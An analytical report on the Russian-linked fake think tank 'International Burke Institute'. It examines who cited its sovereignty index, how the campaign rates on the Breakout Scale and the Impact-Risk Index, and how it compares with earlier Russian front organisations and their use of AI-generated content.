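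Press coverage can reach more people than the propaganda it describes. RTL's *Ingérences russes* (2026) reports that pro-Russian fakes about French presidential candidates received wide media attention, although very few internet users had seen them directly. The same is probably true of IBI's ordinary posts, and readers who learn of the institute from an exposé should not count towards its success.

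Even complete records from IBI's site and accounts would miss some of its audience. Šlerka found IBI content on websites that imitated magazines such as Forbes and Rolling Stone, and the institute's own logs would not include people who read it there. The Insider also found ties between IBI's leaders and political activists, rabbis and members of the Israeli parliament, but cautioned that public figures who attended events with the connected organisations did not necessarily know of any link to a Kremlin campaign. No audience count would include a conversation with a legislator, which could matter more than thousands of views on Telegram.

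## Who cited the institute

View and follower counts don't include people who come across the institute's work in other publications. Šlerka reports that the Burke Sovereignty Index and several IBI studies made their way into "reputable media outlets and academic texts". This is the most important claim about others using the institute's work, because it suggests that people outside the operation took the institute for a real source.

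A citation shows that an outsider trusted the institute only if it is independent, meaning that a journalist or scholar found the index and chose to use it. A text is a placement if somebody connected with IBI wrote, submitted or paid for it. Some texts appear on imitation sites, which copy the name and look of a known publication. Placements and imitation sites can also associate the index with a respectable name.

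Three texts about the index have exact dates: Foreign Policy Blogs' *Greece vs. England* (2026), a preprint called *The Sovereignty Gap* (2026), and International Business Times' *The Burke Index* (2026). The table also includes two groups of appearances that Šlerka and VSquare found.

| Where the material appeared | Date | What it used | How it got there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign Policy Blogs | 20 March 2026 | The index's framework and one score | Unknown |
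| *The Sovereignty Gap*, on a political science preprint server | 15 May 2026 | The index itself | Its authors submitted it |
| International Business Times | 14 September 2026 | The index's method | An outside contributor; payment unknown |
| Israeli media outlets | Reported 22 October 2026 | IBI material | Partly through a promoter who admitted taking cash (VSquare) |
| Sites imitating magazines such as Forbes and Rolling Stone | Reported 7 October 2026 | IBI content | Imitation sites (Šlerka) |

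### A blog post on Greece and Britain

Foreign Policy Blogs is a group blog and not part of the magazine Foreign Policy. Its article argues that neither joining the euro nor leaving the EU gives a country full independence. The body uses the name Burke thirteen times, in phrases such as "in Burke terms", as if the index were an established method.

The article takes very little of its evidence from the index, though. It gives one score, about 77 out of 100 for Britain's political sovereignty, and none for Greece. Its other figures are ordinary statistics, such as Greek public debt of about 180% of GDP in 2015 and a forecast by the UK's Office for Budget Responsibility that Brexit will cut national income by 4%.

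That is an odd way to cite an index, since writers usually want the numbers and this article mainly spreads the name. A promoter would want that, but a writer who had just discovered the framework and liked it might do the same. Neither the article nor the author's biography mentions a connection to IBI, which is what we would expect if there were none. The citation may well be independent.

The article partly matches the campaign's complaints about the EU, since it concludes that Greece "sacrificed crisis autonomy" by staying in the euro. But it also criticizes Brexit, and economists were making the point about Greece long before IBI existed.

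### The preprint

*The Sovereignty Gap* appeared as a first version on the preprint server of the American Political Science Association (APSA), the main professional body for political scientists in the United States. Preprints are papers that authors make public before peer review, and this one carried a notice that it had not been reviewed.

According to its abstract, the paper "introduces the Burke Sovereignty Index", although Foreign Policy Blogs had already used the index eight weeks earlier. People citing someone else's index don't usually say they are introducing it, so the wording suggests that the authors were presenting the index as their own work. If so, the preprint came from the index's makers and does not count as uptake.

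The paper claims less for the scores than the people who promoted them do. It calls them "heuristic estimates" and describes the pilot scores as "illustrative rather than externally replicated". This means that a country with 80 points is not necessarily twice as sovereign as one with 40, and that no outside researcher has reproduced the results. These caveats undermine the ranking on IBI's website, which has to combine scores from seven areas. Adding or averaging those scores makes sense only if a point means roughly the same thing in each area. The caveats also undermine the Foreign Policy Blogs article, which treats Britain's 77 as a strong sign of constitutional independence.

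The paper discusses Libya in 2011, Iran, the United States and China, and applies the index to the sharing of military costs within NATO. It concludes that military and economic dominance cannot keep a country autonomous while its education, supply chains and political cohesion decline. IBI's essay about Trump in Beijing similarly describes the top-ranked country giving away its advantage. But many American strategists have the same worry, so the argument is not evidence of who wrote the paper or why.

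*The Sovereignty Gap* fits the subject and timing of the fabricated papers that Meta found on academic hosting platforms, but calling it one of them would require evidence that its authors do not exist, and nobody appears to have published any. One of the people in Israel who may have represented IBI could have submitted it, or a real scholar could have worked on the index in good faith, as local researchers did for the fake research centre in the Dark Clark case. APSA could probably settle the matter by asking the authors to confirm their identities through their universities and comparing their names with the personas in Meta's records.

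Whoever wrote it, the preprint can gain an appearance of scholarly standing from its hosting platform that the institute's own website could not give it. Such platforms generally check whether a submission looks like research and leave readers to judge whether the results are right. Academic search engines can then list the paper next to journal articles. A student who found this one would see APSA's name on the page, but the abstract and keywords do not mention the International Burke Institute.

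### Contributor content and cash

International Business Times published its article twenty days after OpenAI's report. It labelled the piece "Contributor Content", signalling that this was not its own reporting, and gave the byline as "Created by Matthew Edwards". There is no "paid" or "sponsored" label next to the headline. The "Contributor Content" label doesn't show whether anyone paid for the article, since some publishers sell space to contributors and others give it away.

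The page's code also excludes the article from Google News but allows it to appear in ordinary Google search. Publishers often use this setting for commercial or outside material, so International Business Times probably did not regard the article as news. Ordinary search may be enough for a promoter, because someone who looks up the "Burke Index" can find a friendly explanation of it on a well-known outlet's website.

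The article reads like a product description. It explains that the index has 49 indicators, seven for each area, and that sovereignty depends on whether a country could replace a supplier it relies on, not on whether it is self-sufficient. By that logic, a country that buys its gas from five neighbours is more sovereign than one that buys it all from a single neighbour. The idea is sensible, which may help explain why an editor would consider the index worth printing. The article introduces the institute only as the developer of the index, without mentioning OpenAI or Russia.

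The evidence of payment is stronger in Israel. According to VSquare, one of the experts who spread IBI's material across Israeli media admitted receiving cash, then tried to retract the admission. The admission is probably more credible than the retraction, since people rarely invent an embarrassing payment. Still, a retracted admission is weaker evidence than a contract or a bank record, and it does not show that anyone else who wrote about the index took money.

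The payment also shows why independent citations are hard to recognise. An editor may accept an article without knowing that somebody has paid its author, and readers will also take it for ordinary journalism. Šlerka reported the citations in reputable media two weeks before VSquare reported the cash, so some of those citations could turn out to be paid promotion.

The list of partners may have reassured editors who looked up the institute. Besides UNICEF, the list included the United Nations, UNESCO, the World Bank and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. All five told The Insider that they had never worked with IBI. An email to any of them would have exposed the claim as false, but few editors would send one before quoting a country's rank.

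### Imitation sites

Šlerka found IBI content on sites imitating magazines such as Forbes and Rolling Stone. No editor at those magazines chose it, so these appearances are not citations, whoever runs the sites. They can still fool readers, because both magazines license their names to real local editions around the world, and an unfamiliar edition may not look suspicious. Anyone who compiles the institute's press coverage by publication name, without checking the web addresses, could also mistakenly credit IBI with coverage in Forbes.

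VSquare also found that AI-driven accounts on TikTok, YouTube and X promoted IBI's studies and carried interviews with "western opinion leaders". The same interviews appeared on Doppelgänger's fake news websites, which copy the look of real outlets. VSquare sees this overlap as a sign of a link between IBI and the Russian presidential administration, whose staff oversee Doppelgänger.

The overlap suggests a link but doesn't prove one, because anyone can copy an interview. VSquare overstates its partner's finding when it writes that Investigace.cz "tied the project to" the Social Design Agency, since Šlerka found no evidence that the agency ran IBI.

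### After the exposure

The institute kept its false listings online after OpenAI and Meta acted. On 7 October, six weeks after the exposure, Šlerka could still link to the page that presented the unwitting Czech vice-rector as an IBI expert.

The hackers' parody was online by the evening of 22 October, when The Insider (2026) described it in a Russian-language article. According to The Insider, the hackers had renamed IBI the "Ilya Boxer Institute", after Ilya Gambashidze, the head of the Social Design Agency, and replaced the ranking with a "Boxer Sovereignty Index". Until the institute recovered the site, at most eleven days later, anyone who followed an old link to its homepage would have found advertisements for underwear.

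There is less evidence that outsiders kept citing the institute after the exposure. The International Business Times article came out afterwards, but an outside contributor supplied it, so it is better evidence of continued promotion than of continued trust. The contributor may even have submitted it before 25 August, since contributed articles can wait weeks for publication.

### How citations last, and how little they prove

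After the operators' accounts are banned, an article on another publisher's site stays up until that publisher removes or corrects it, and the publisher may never learn that the source was fake. For example, a student could quote Britain's score of 77 from Foreign Policy Blogs, and a later writer or chatbot could take it from the student's essay, perhaps without mentioning the institute. The number could then continue to circulate even if IBI's website disappeared.

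Citations of the institute are harder to trace because its name varies, and a search for one exact name could miss texts that use another. International Business Times wrote about the "Burke Index", the preprint abbreviates the name to "BSI", and the organisation registered in Israel is called "The Burke International Institute".

Now that the institute has been exposed, new citations from careful writers may become rare. Anyone who looks up its full name is likely to find the reports about Russia, and a careful editor would then drop the reference. Old citations may remain for years.

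Genuine citations would show that the campaign spread beyond its own accounts, and could raise its rating on scales that measure such spread. They would be weak evidence that it changed anyone's mind, partly because investigators report the citations they find, while nobody knows how many editors ignored the institute. If IBI had sent its index to 500 newsrooms and five had printed it, the list of five might look impressive even though 99% of the newsrooms had turned it down.

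Academic citations are also easy to overrate. A reference to the index may be one of eighty in a paper, and most readers never look it up. Some citations of "IBI studies" could be to research that IBI copied. A scholar who found Yunas Samad's study of the China-Pakistan Economic Corridor on the site and cited it under the false byline would have given the institute undeserved credit, but would have learned about Pakistan from a real expert rather than from the operators.

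An article full of references to the index may still rely on it very little. A reader of the Foreign Policy Blogs piece might conclude that the euro took away Greece's independence, but the debt figures and the 2015 referendum, in which 61% of voters rejected the creditors' terms, support that conclusion without anything from IBI. A researcher could test whether the index added anything by giving some readers the published article and others a version without the Burke score and vocabulary, then comparing their opinions.

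## How the campaign scores on impact scales

OpenAI placed the Burke Institute campaign "at the lower end of Category Three" on the Breakout Scale, which sorts influence operations into six categories by how far they have spread. Ben Nimmo, an investigator who later joined OpenAI, published the scale with the Brookings Institution in 2020. He restated it with more examples in an essay for *Perspectives for Influence Operations Investigators* (Smith, Bateman and Jackson, 2022).

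To rate an operation, an investigator counts the communities that have seen its material and the platforms that carry it. Nimmo defines a community as a group of like-minded people who get news or other content from the same source, such as the members of a Facebook group or the readers of a local newspaper. He also treats traditional media and celebrities' public statements as platforms.

| Category | What puts an operation there | Nimmo's example |
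|---|---|---|
| One | One platform and one community | Twitter bots that repost only each other |
| Two | Several platforms without breakout, or one platform and several communities | Secondary Infektion, a Russian operation that posted forgeries on more than 300 platforms and forums, usually without any response from real users |
| Three | Several platforms, with several communities sharing the material on each | Spamouflage, a pro-Chinese operation, when influencers in Hong Kong, Pakistan, the UK and Venezuela spread its posts in late 2020 |
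| Four | Uncritical reporting by mainstream media | A 2017 Los Angeles Times article that embedded two tweets from Russian troll accounts |
| Five | Amplification by a celebrity, which can mean a politician | Jeremy Corbyn, then leader of the UK opposition, presenting leaked documents that Secondary Infektion had planted online |
| Six | A direct effect on events, laws, policy or diplomacy, or a credible risk of one | Pakistan summoning the Swiss ambassador over an event run by Indian Chronicles, a pro-Indian operation |

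Nimmo says the scale measures "potential impact". He reasons that an operation can influence people only if they see its material, so a lack of viewers is a sign of failure, but viewers alone are not enough for success. A low rating is therefore fairly good evidence that an operation achieved little, while a high rating is much weaker evidence that it changed anything.

### Category Two or Three?

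OpenAI summarised Category Three as "multiple platforms, with some indications of breakout to authentic audiences". Nimmo's definition is stricter because it requires several communities on each platform to share the material. IBI's operators used at least eight platforms, so the rating depends on whether real communities shared the material.

OpenAI did not say what its indications of breakout were. The Telegram channels had thousands of followers in several countries, but OpenAI calls them the operation's own channels. Nimmo puts a partisan Facebook page with thousands of followers in Category One if nobody shares its posts elsewhere. The operators also replied to real Substack users, who presumably saw the replies, but OpenAI published no example of a user sharing one.

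OpenAI's earlier report *Operation "Helgoland Bite"* (2025) describes a Russian operation with more than 27,000 followers on X, more than OpenAI reported for a typical IBI-linked Telegram channel. Sites in the Pravda network also regularly copied the operation's Telegram posts. OpenAI still put it towards the upper end of Category Two because it found little authentic engagement. By that standard, IBI's Telegram subscribers alone should not have lifted it into Category Three.

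The operation in *Operation "Stop News"* (2024) had a much smaller following. Most of its X accounts had fewer than 100 followers, and Meta counted 2,100 followers on Facebook and Instagram. However, several local organisations, including a Welsh school, a Yorkshire church and a Californian business association, had announced "information partnerships" with its fake news sites. OpenAI put the operation in Category Three mainly because of these partnerships, although it didn't know whether the sites had made much use of them.

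IBI claimed much more prominent partners, but those that reporters asked denied any connection. Its closest equivalent to the Yorkshire church is the handful of real people in Israel who may have represented it at conferences. If organisers accepted them as speakers, they reached real communities outside the operation's own accounts. Foreign Policy Blogs had also used the index by then, though OpenAI's report does not mention this.

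Category Two therefore fits the published social media evidence better. The lower end of Category Three is defensible if OpenAI counted the conferences or had seen real users share IBI's posts.

### OpenAI's other ratings

OpenAI described three more operations in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) and two Chinese campaigns in *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026). The table shows how OpenAI rated them.

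| Operation | OpenAI's report | Rating | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop News | October 2024 | Three | Real organisations announced partnerships |
| Helgoland Bite | June 2025 | Upper end of Two | Several platforms, little authentic engagement |
| Fish Food | February 2026 | Top end of Three | Wide spread on social media |
| Trolling Stone | February 2026 | Low end of Four | Articles on Argentine news sites |
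| No Bell | February 2026 | Low end of Four | Articles on African news sites |
| Tech and Tariffs | June 2026 | One | One platform, no breakout |
| Data Center Bandwagon | June 2026 | None given | No evidence of "meaningful breakout" |
| Burke Institute | August 2026 | Lower end of Three | Several platforms, some signs of breakout |

The categories do not rank operations by audience size. Fish Food supplied posts to Rybar, a Russian military blog whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. No Bell's largest Facebook Page had about 3,000 followers, but OpenAI rated No Bell higher than Fish Food because news sites published its articles. IBI and Fish Food share a category despite having very different followings.

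OpenAI tries to soften such differences by writing "lower end" or "top end". Nimmo's essay sets no thresholds for these finer grades, so it is hard to check whether OpenAI applies them consistently. OpenAI also gave Data Center Bandwagon no category, although the operators posted on several platforms without meaningful breakout, which would normally mean Category Two.

### The case for Category Four

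An operation reaches Category Four when mainstream media report its material uncritically. Journalists do not have to endorse the claims, because the breakout is the spread of those claims to a new audience. News reports about IBI's exposure do not count, since they warned readers about the institute.

OpenAI's two ratings at the low end of Category Four are the closest precedents for the articles that used or promoted IBI's index. Trolling Stone defended Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader arrested in Argentina. Its Facebook Pages typically had a few hundred followers, and its posts usually got fewer than ten reactions, comments or shares. But regional news outlets in Argentina appear to have published some of its articles. OpenAI could not confirm how the operators submitted them or why the outlets accepted them.

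No Bell placed commentary praising Russia and criticising Ukraine on African news sites, often under the name "Dr Manuel Godsin". OpenAI found 53 articles with that byline, including one in South Africa's Sunday Independent, but found no credible evidence that Godsin existed.

OpenAI thus accepts regional outlets as mainstream media and counts articles that the operators planted. This makes the standard for Category Four fairly low, but even a planted article can expose a newspaper's readers to the operators' material.

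By the same standard, some of the appearances in the previous section would probably put IBI in Category Four:

- **Israeli media:** These are the strongest case if at least one of the outlets that carried IBI material was an ordinary news organisation. The promoter's admission that he took cash would not matter, because OpenAI did not require independent interest from editors in the earlier cases.
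- **International Business Times:** The outlet is well known and the article took the index at face value. But an outside contributor supplied it, and the publisher kept it out of Google News.
- **Foreign Policy Blogs:** The article adopted the index's vocabulary without criticism, but a group blog is a doubtful example of mainstream media.
- **The preprint and the imitation sites:** Neither counts as mainstream media.

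It is also debatable whether the International Business Times article carried the operation's claims. It explained how an index works and did not mention Russia, whereas the No Bell articles made political arguments. The article probably should count, because the promoters' main job was to make people take the institute and its index seriously. But a stricter investigator could reasonably require the article to include one of the institute's claims about a country.

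Šlerka found that the index and several studies reached reputable media, which also supports a higher rating. On balance, judging by OpenAI's precedents, IBI was at the low end of Category Four by October 2026. If only reporting by an outlet's own journalists counted, the articles with a known origin would not be enough for that category.

The evidence doesn't support a higher category. IBI listed Chomsky and Fukuyama as experts, but they did not promote it, so their names don't make it a Category Five operation. The "western opinion leaders" in its interviews would qualify it only if one of them had a large following and shared the material. One of the institute's founders lobbied members of the Israeli parliament, but nobody has reported a resulting speech, bill or vote, so there is no basis for Category Six.

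### When to score it

Nimmo writes that investigators should recalculate a rating when new data emerge. A rating can rise because the operation achieves a new breakout or because investigators discover an old one. The International Business Times article was a new breakout, since it appeared after OpenAI's report. But if Israeli outlets printed IBI material before 25 August, the campaign was already in Category Four when OpenAI put it in Category Three. OpenAI's rating would then have been too low, though reasonable given what it knew.

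For long campaigns, Nimmo recommends rating individual moments as well as the whole. Spamouflage usually stayed in Category Two, but one of its pandemic videos reached Category Five when Venezuela's foreign minister shared it with 1.7 million followers. An investigator could describe IBI the same way, which would be more informative than a single rating for the whole campaign. Its ordinary posts mostly stayed in Category Two or at the bottom of Three, and a few moments in the press probably reached Category Four.

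### What the rating leaves out

Nimmo did not design the scale to measure belief change. He writes that estimating an operation's actual impact on a society would require later analysis of much larger data sets. Two operations can therefore share a category even if one persuaded thousands and the other persuaded nobody.

The rating also does not reflect how long the material lasts. An article that a newspaper deletes after a day can produce the same rating as one that stays online for ten years. The rating also does not fall when an operation loses its assets. The October hack of IBI's website did not undo any earlier breakout, so it was no reason to lower the category.

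The rating does not account for cost either. IBI's operators spent about $6,400 on advertising, but the campaign would be in the same category if they had spent $640,000 to get the same spread. A cheap Category Three operation may matter more to a government than an expensive one, because its operators can afford to repeat it.

Impact scales give almost no weight to capacity that the operators have not yet used. In the Fish Food case, one user asked ChatGPT to edit a proposal for election interference in Africa that included plans for a network of local agents and large events. The most ambitious project the user discussed had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year. OpenAI found no activity on the ground that matched these plans, and it based its rating on how far the social media posts spread.

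That approach is sensible for measuring spread, since an unused plan has not reached anyone. But it means that investigators cannot use IBI's rating to test OpenAI and Brandt's conclusion that its infrastructure was significant. If the operators had built the same institute and never advertised it, the rating would have been much lower. Nimmo makes a partial exception for Category Six, which includes operations that pose a credible risk of a real-world effect. However, he requires detailed and specific signs of both intent and ability, and a general capacity to publish more papers would not meet that test.

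The conference paper *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the scale suits operations that are meant to go viral but works less well for those that don't need wide exposure. It cites a commercial operation that used Anthropic's chatbot Claude to run fake personas for political clients. Anthropic concluded from that case that investigators also needed ways to assess "relationship building and community integration".

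This criticism partly applies to IBI, whose founders and promoters sought both followers and contacts with politicians and editors. But the Breakout Scale can measure the results of such contacts. If one legislator changed a policy because of an IBI report, the campaign would be in Category Six, even if nobody else had read the report. The scale doesn't measure the earlier stage, when an operator is gaining the legislator's trust and has not yet asked for anything.

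### Other ways to score the institute

EU DisinfoLab's *Decoding disinformation impact frameworks and indicators* (2025) compared six frameworks and found that only the Breakout Scale and EU DisinfoLab's own Impact-Risk Index give clear instructions for measuring impact, with scoring systems and thresholds. EU DisinfoLab has an interest in that conclusion, but it admits that none of the frameworks has a well-developed method for measuring psychological and social effects.

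Miguel Serrano, Sessa and Lesplingart (2025) updated the Impact-Risk Index to account for AI. A researcher scores eight indicators, divides each score by the maximum for that indicator, and averages the eight results. An average of up to 0.25 means low risk, up to 0.50 moderate, up to 0.75 high, and above 0.75 "alarming".

The index is meant for single hoaxes. Applying it to a whole campaign probably inflates the score, because a campaign uses more platforms and formats than one false story does. The table gives a cautious score for IBI, with no points where the facts are missing or disputed. The maximums come from adding up the points available for each indicator.

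| Indicator | What is known about IBI | Points | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares and reactions | No published count | 0 of 4 | 0 |
| Views | Low for typical posts, unknown for advertisements | 0 of 3 | 0 |
| Platforms | More than five, with coordinated accounts | 3 of 4 | 0.75 |
| Languages | More than one, with machine translation | 2 of 2 | 1 |
| Mainstream media | Disputed | 0 of 1 | 0 |
| Type of actor | Undisclosed AI personas | 1 of 3 | 0.33 |
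| Formats | Includes realistic AI-generated video | 2 of 2 | 1 |
| Call to action | None reported | 0 of 4 | 0 |

The average is 0.39, a moderate risk, even though this calculation assumes the campaign had almost no audience. The entire score comes from how the operators made and distributed the material.

The campaign's use of AI raises its score considerably. If the operators had used human translators and actors instead and reached the same number of viewers, the score would fall to 0.22, a low risk. Miguel Serrano and colleagues justify the extra point for AI personas by arguing that people are more likely to believe someone who seems human. That may be true of people who encounter a persona, but IBI's Instagram accounts had only about 200 followers between them.

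A single article in mainstream media would raise the score from 0.39 to 0.51, just inside the high-risk band, so the dispute over Category Four matters on this index too. If the advertisements also brought between 100,000 and a million views, the score would be 0.59. The index counts paid views, which the Breakout Scale largely ignores unless they spread the material to new communities.

The EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, takes a different approach in its *Report on FIMI Threats* (2026), which covers foreign information manipulation and interference (FIMI). The executive summary, which appears in the Social Science Research Council's *4th EEAS Report on Foreign Information Manipulation and Interference Threats*, describes a playbook for finding and disrupting the infrastructure, intermediaries and suppliers that operations depend on.

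For IBI, that would mean looking at the website's hosting company, the accounts that paid for advertising, the organisation registered in Israel and the promoter who admitted taking cash. This approach gives more weight to infrastructure than either scoring system does. It helps governments decide where to intervene, but it doesn't show whether the institute influenced anyone.

### Why investigators still use the Breakout Scale

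Investigators can apply the Breakout Scale within days, using public posts and articles, while an operation is still running. Measuring changes in belief could take months and might require data that only the platforms have. A rough rating can be more useful than a precise one finished after an election, because it is ready in time to guide decisions.

The Breakout Scale also makes it harder to exaggerate a weak operation. Secondary Infektion sounded formidable because it used hundreds of platforms, but it usually stayed in Category Two because real users ignored it. A think tank with hundreds of listed experts, reports on nearly 200 countries and accounts on eight platforms can sound formidable in the same way. The Impact-Risk Index is weaker on this point because it can give a campaign without an audience a moderate score.

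Investigators can also use the categories to decide whether to publish. Nimmo suggests they may do better to keep watching an operation in Category One or Two until they know who runs it. For Category Three, he suggests they may want to tell the platforms before the public, because careless publicity could push the operation into Category Four. OpenAI seems to have done something similar with IBI, since it probably alerted Meta before publishing its report.

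## Whether the fake institute is an advance on earlier operations

Impact scales don't measure unused capacity, so they can't show whether the Burke Institute's infrastructure was notable. Comparing it with the fronts that Russian operators built earlier is a better test. Brandt called the case a sign of progress in influence operations, but she does not compare it with any specific earlier operation in her article.

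### Brandt's argument

Brandt writes that the operators' posts led to what looked like a credible research body, with affiliates, papers and its own index. With AI, she adds, the operators could promote the institute in several languages "without the language mistakes that previously gave campaigns away" and give its promoters generated faces and videos.

From this she concludes that AI helps operators produce targeted content at scale and makes them harder to identify. She also notes that the campaign ran on many platforms, including sites that host academic papers, and sees this as typical of how influence campaigns have matured over the past decade.

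She writes that AI is "accelerating, if not wholly revolutionizing" foreign information operations. "If not" can mean "but not" or "perhaps even", but the rest of the article favours the first reading. She acknowledges that Russia has long spread its campaigns across platforms and disguised its material as the work of authentic local voices. So she is making the modest claim that AI helps operators do familiar things faster and better. To test it, we need to know how much of IBI was new and how much AI improved it.

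### Earlier fronts

The Strategic Culture Foundation, an online journal, began publishing in English in September 2010. DFRLab's *Facebook takes down assets linked to Russian disinformation outlet* (2020) cites a US State Department report that ties the journal to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The journal published Western fringe writers, which helped to hide that connection. In *Removing Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior*, Gleicher (2020) announced that Facebook had removed a network promoting the journal. The network's fake personas posed as editors and researchers and asked people for articles.

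The same announcement covered IBI's closest precedent, United World International (UWI), a website that purported to be an independent think tank based mainly in Turkey. Fake accounts posing as people in Turkey, Canada and the United States promoted it and recruited writers. Facebook linked the operation to people who had worked with the Internet Research Agency, the Russian "troll factory" known for interfering in the 2016 US election.

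UWI had some real support. DFRLab's *Disinformation campaign removed by Facebook linked to Russia’s Internet Research Agency* (2020) found that UWI appeared to use real Turkish authors and that Strategika, a French think tank, listed UWI as a partner on its website. IBI had only its own claims of such support, which UNICEF and others denied.

Researchers had named this kind of front before IBI published anything. A March 2025 copy of DISARM, a catalogue of manipulation techniques, includes a "Think Tank Persona" and applies the label to the Turkish case in its entry *Technique T0143.002*. Facebook had not said whether the think tank in that case was authentic, so the entry does not classify it as fabricated. IBI is similarly hard to classify, because a handful of real people in Israel may have represented it and OpenAI could not determine their relationship to the institute.

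PeaceData, a supposed news outlet, also had links to people from the Internet Research Agency. In *IRA Again*, Nimmo, François and colleagues (2020) identified six invented staff members with AI-generated faces. The outlet hired real freelancers, mostly beginners, who apparently didn't know who was behind it. Between February and August 2020 it published more than 500 articles in English and 200 in Arabic, some of them copied.

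A more recent front, the fictitious "vocepentru / rvm" research institute, served as cover for opinion surveys aimed at Moldova. Meta attributes the campaign to ANO Dialog, an organisation founded by Moscow's city government, and a Russian public relations firm. The surveys often asked emotionally charged, leading questions, and the operators then advertised the results as trustworthy statistics. The Burke Sovereignty Index similarly makes political claims look like measurements.

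The same campaign placed favourable articles about Kirill Dmitriev, a representative of the Russian president, on American websites that charge for publication, while circulating a survey on whether Americans viewed him positively. The operators may have been trying to measure their effect on opinion, which nobody has reported IBI's operators doing.

Surveys can also spread a claim before anyone publishes the results. Stratcom.md's *Report on Public Awareness of Information Manipulation* (2026), from a Moldovan government centre, describes a different survey, which a Russian company ran in March 2026. One question wrongly implied that Moldova's president had publicly called for unification with Romania and a referendum on it.

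Earlier operations against Moldova had also used organisations of this kind. Stratcom.md (2026) lists pseudo-experts, pseudo-NGOs and rigged surveys among the methods used against the country between May and September 2025. Recorded Future (2025) describes inauthentic "investigations" of Moldova's president and ruling party by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, which presents itself as a human rights group.

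The table compares IBI with the three fronts from 2020. It adds Facebook and Instagram followers together, so it may count some people twice.

| Front | Time publishing before Facebook or Meta acted | Followers | Source of the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic Culture Foundation | 10 years in English | 62,000 | An earlier Facebook investigation |
| United World International | About 2 years | 10,500 | FBI |
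| PeaceData | About 9 months | 14,000 | FBI |
| Burke Institute | A year or less | 400 | OpenAI |

PeaceData's figure is probably inflated. One of its Arabic posts received eight likes on 19 May 2020, and a nearly identical post received more than 9,600 the next day. UWI is a fairer comparison with IBI. It had about 26 times as many followers and spent less on advertising, about $4,800 compared with IBI's $6,400. Even so, DFRLab judged UWI's impact "quite limited", since most of its recent tweets drew fewer than ten reactions and its YouTube channel had 68 subscribers.

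IBI therefore did worse than its closest precedent at building an audience on these platforms, and it didn't stay hidden any longer. With so few cases, the difference in how long the operations stayed hidden may be luck, because exposure often depended on a tip.

### Doppelganger's different approach

Doppelganger's operators copy the websites of real news outlets instead of building an institution with its own name. A copied site looks trustworthy at once because readers already know the outlet, but the outlet can expose the copy by saying it never published the article. No genuine institute owns the name "International Burke Institute", so none could disown its reports, but readers did not recognize the name at first.

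By late 2024, Doppelganger had become a high-volume, low-quality operation on Meta's platforms. It bought advertisements that placed a few words over an image and didn't link to any website. Meta calls these "memes to nowhere". The campaign did not try to build an audience. It stopped for more than a month in early 2026, returned in March to target Hungary before its election, and went back to France and Germany in late May.

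The organisations behind Doppelganger have also started smaller campaigns that resemble IBI more closely. The Social Design Agency created fake local news brands for audiences in the EU and Ukraine. ANO Dialog invented members of the Armenian diaspora, including a 25-year-old called Ani who supposedly split her time between Berlin and Yerevan. Meta attributes this variety to years of pressure from its defences. That is plausible, but it also makes Meta look good, and the operators may have wanted to try something else.

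This move towards carefully built identities began well before 2026. In their 2020 report on PeaceData, Nimmo and colleagues described a trend towards fewer, more convincing accounts. IBI continued that trend and applied it to research.

### What was new

The next table compares each of IBI's features with an earlier or parallel example. A feature marked "new" does not appear in the other operations described here, though someone may have tried it elsewhere.

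| Feature | Example from another operation | IBI's version | New with IBI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented experts | Fake editors and researchers promoting the Strategic Culture Foundation | Fictitious analysts and authors of papers | No |
| Real names misused | Doppelganger's copies of news sites | Scholars listed without their knowledge | Partly: scholars' names |
| Copied research | PeaceData's copied articles | Academic papers, some under false bylines | Partly: academic work |
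| Own index | The Moldovan polling institute's survey results | A ranking of nearly 200 countries | Yes |
| Academic placement | None | Fabricated papers on academic hosting platforms | Yes |
| AI personas | PeaceData's generated profile photos | Photos and videos of the same invented people | Partly: matching video |
| Paid promotion | UWI's Facebook advertisements | Facebook and Instagram advertisements | No |

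The index is the strongest evidence of an advance, and OpenAI called it the campaign's most notable feature. Operators can update an index every year and use it to comment on almost any country, whereas a poll describes one country at one moment. An editor in Prague can also quote the Czech Republic's rank without reading anything else from the institute.

Academic placement is also new in this comparison, although Meta describes it as an attempt and does not report how many scholars read or cited the papers. The combination may matter more than either feature alone. A reader who doubts the index can find papers about it, a list of professors and videos of supposed analysts, which together give more apparent reasons for trust than any of the earlier fronts offered.

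But most of those reasons were weak. Nearly all the articles that OpenAI sampled were copies, and a suspicious reader could find the original by searching for a distinctive sentence. The false affiliations were even easier to disprove, because reporters only had to ask the people on the list. By contrast, the freelancers who wrote for PeaceData could truthfully confirm that they had done so. In that respect, IBI's operators chose a cheaper method than their predecessors, but their disguise was easier to expose.

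Dark Clark, the separate Russian campaign that OpenAI reported in October, was stronger on this point because it recruited real researchers. If its operators learned from earlier fronts, PeaceData would have been a more useful model than IBI's list of borrowed names.

### How much AI helped

Brandt's point about language is partly right. A Russian speaker can use a chatbot to write a natural English post in seconds, and the operators did so. But traces of other languages remained elsewhere in the campaign. The "Svetofor coalition" in IBI's article on Germany closely resembles a 2018 mistake on UWI's YouTube channel, which used "politilogists", from the Russian for political scientists. Brandt was writing about the promotion, so an error on the website does not refute her. The garbled description of the American Observer channel is a better counterexample, because the channel was part of the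 operators' wider promotional work.

PeaceData had already addressed the language problem in 2020 by hiring native speakers as freelance writers. Nimmo and colleagues pointed out that this reduced the risk of basic errors but created witnesses who could describe how the operation worked. IBI's operators replaced some of that labour with a chatbot, which was probably cheaper and quicker but gave OpenAI a record of their requests, including the instruction to hide signs that they were Russian.

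That record is also the main problem with the claim that AI made attribution harder. OpenAI found the institute by following AI-generated posts, and it concluded that even a supporting use of AI "can lead to the broader operation being exposed". If the operators had written the posts themselves, OpenAI would have had no prompts to examine, and Meta might not have received its tip. The operators could also have kept their prompts from OpenAI by running a model on their own computers, so later operations may not be exposed in this way.

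Some evidence supports Brandt. In 2020, Facebook linked UWI to people associated with a specific organisation, while in 2026 Meta could only link IBI to "actors in Russia", a vaguer public attribution. AI may have contributed to this, but so may the VPNs and the possible involvement of people in Israel. In the same report, Meta named the organisations behind other networks, all of which used AI, so AI does not generally prevent precise attribution.

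The claim about scale has less support here. OpenAI found that the operators used ChatGPT for isolated promotional posts, and nobody has published a count showing unusually high output. Before such chatbots were available, PeaceData produced more than 700 articles in about seven months.

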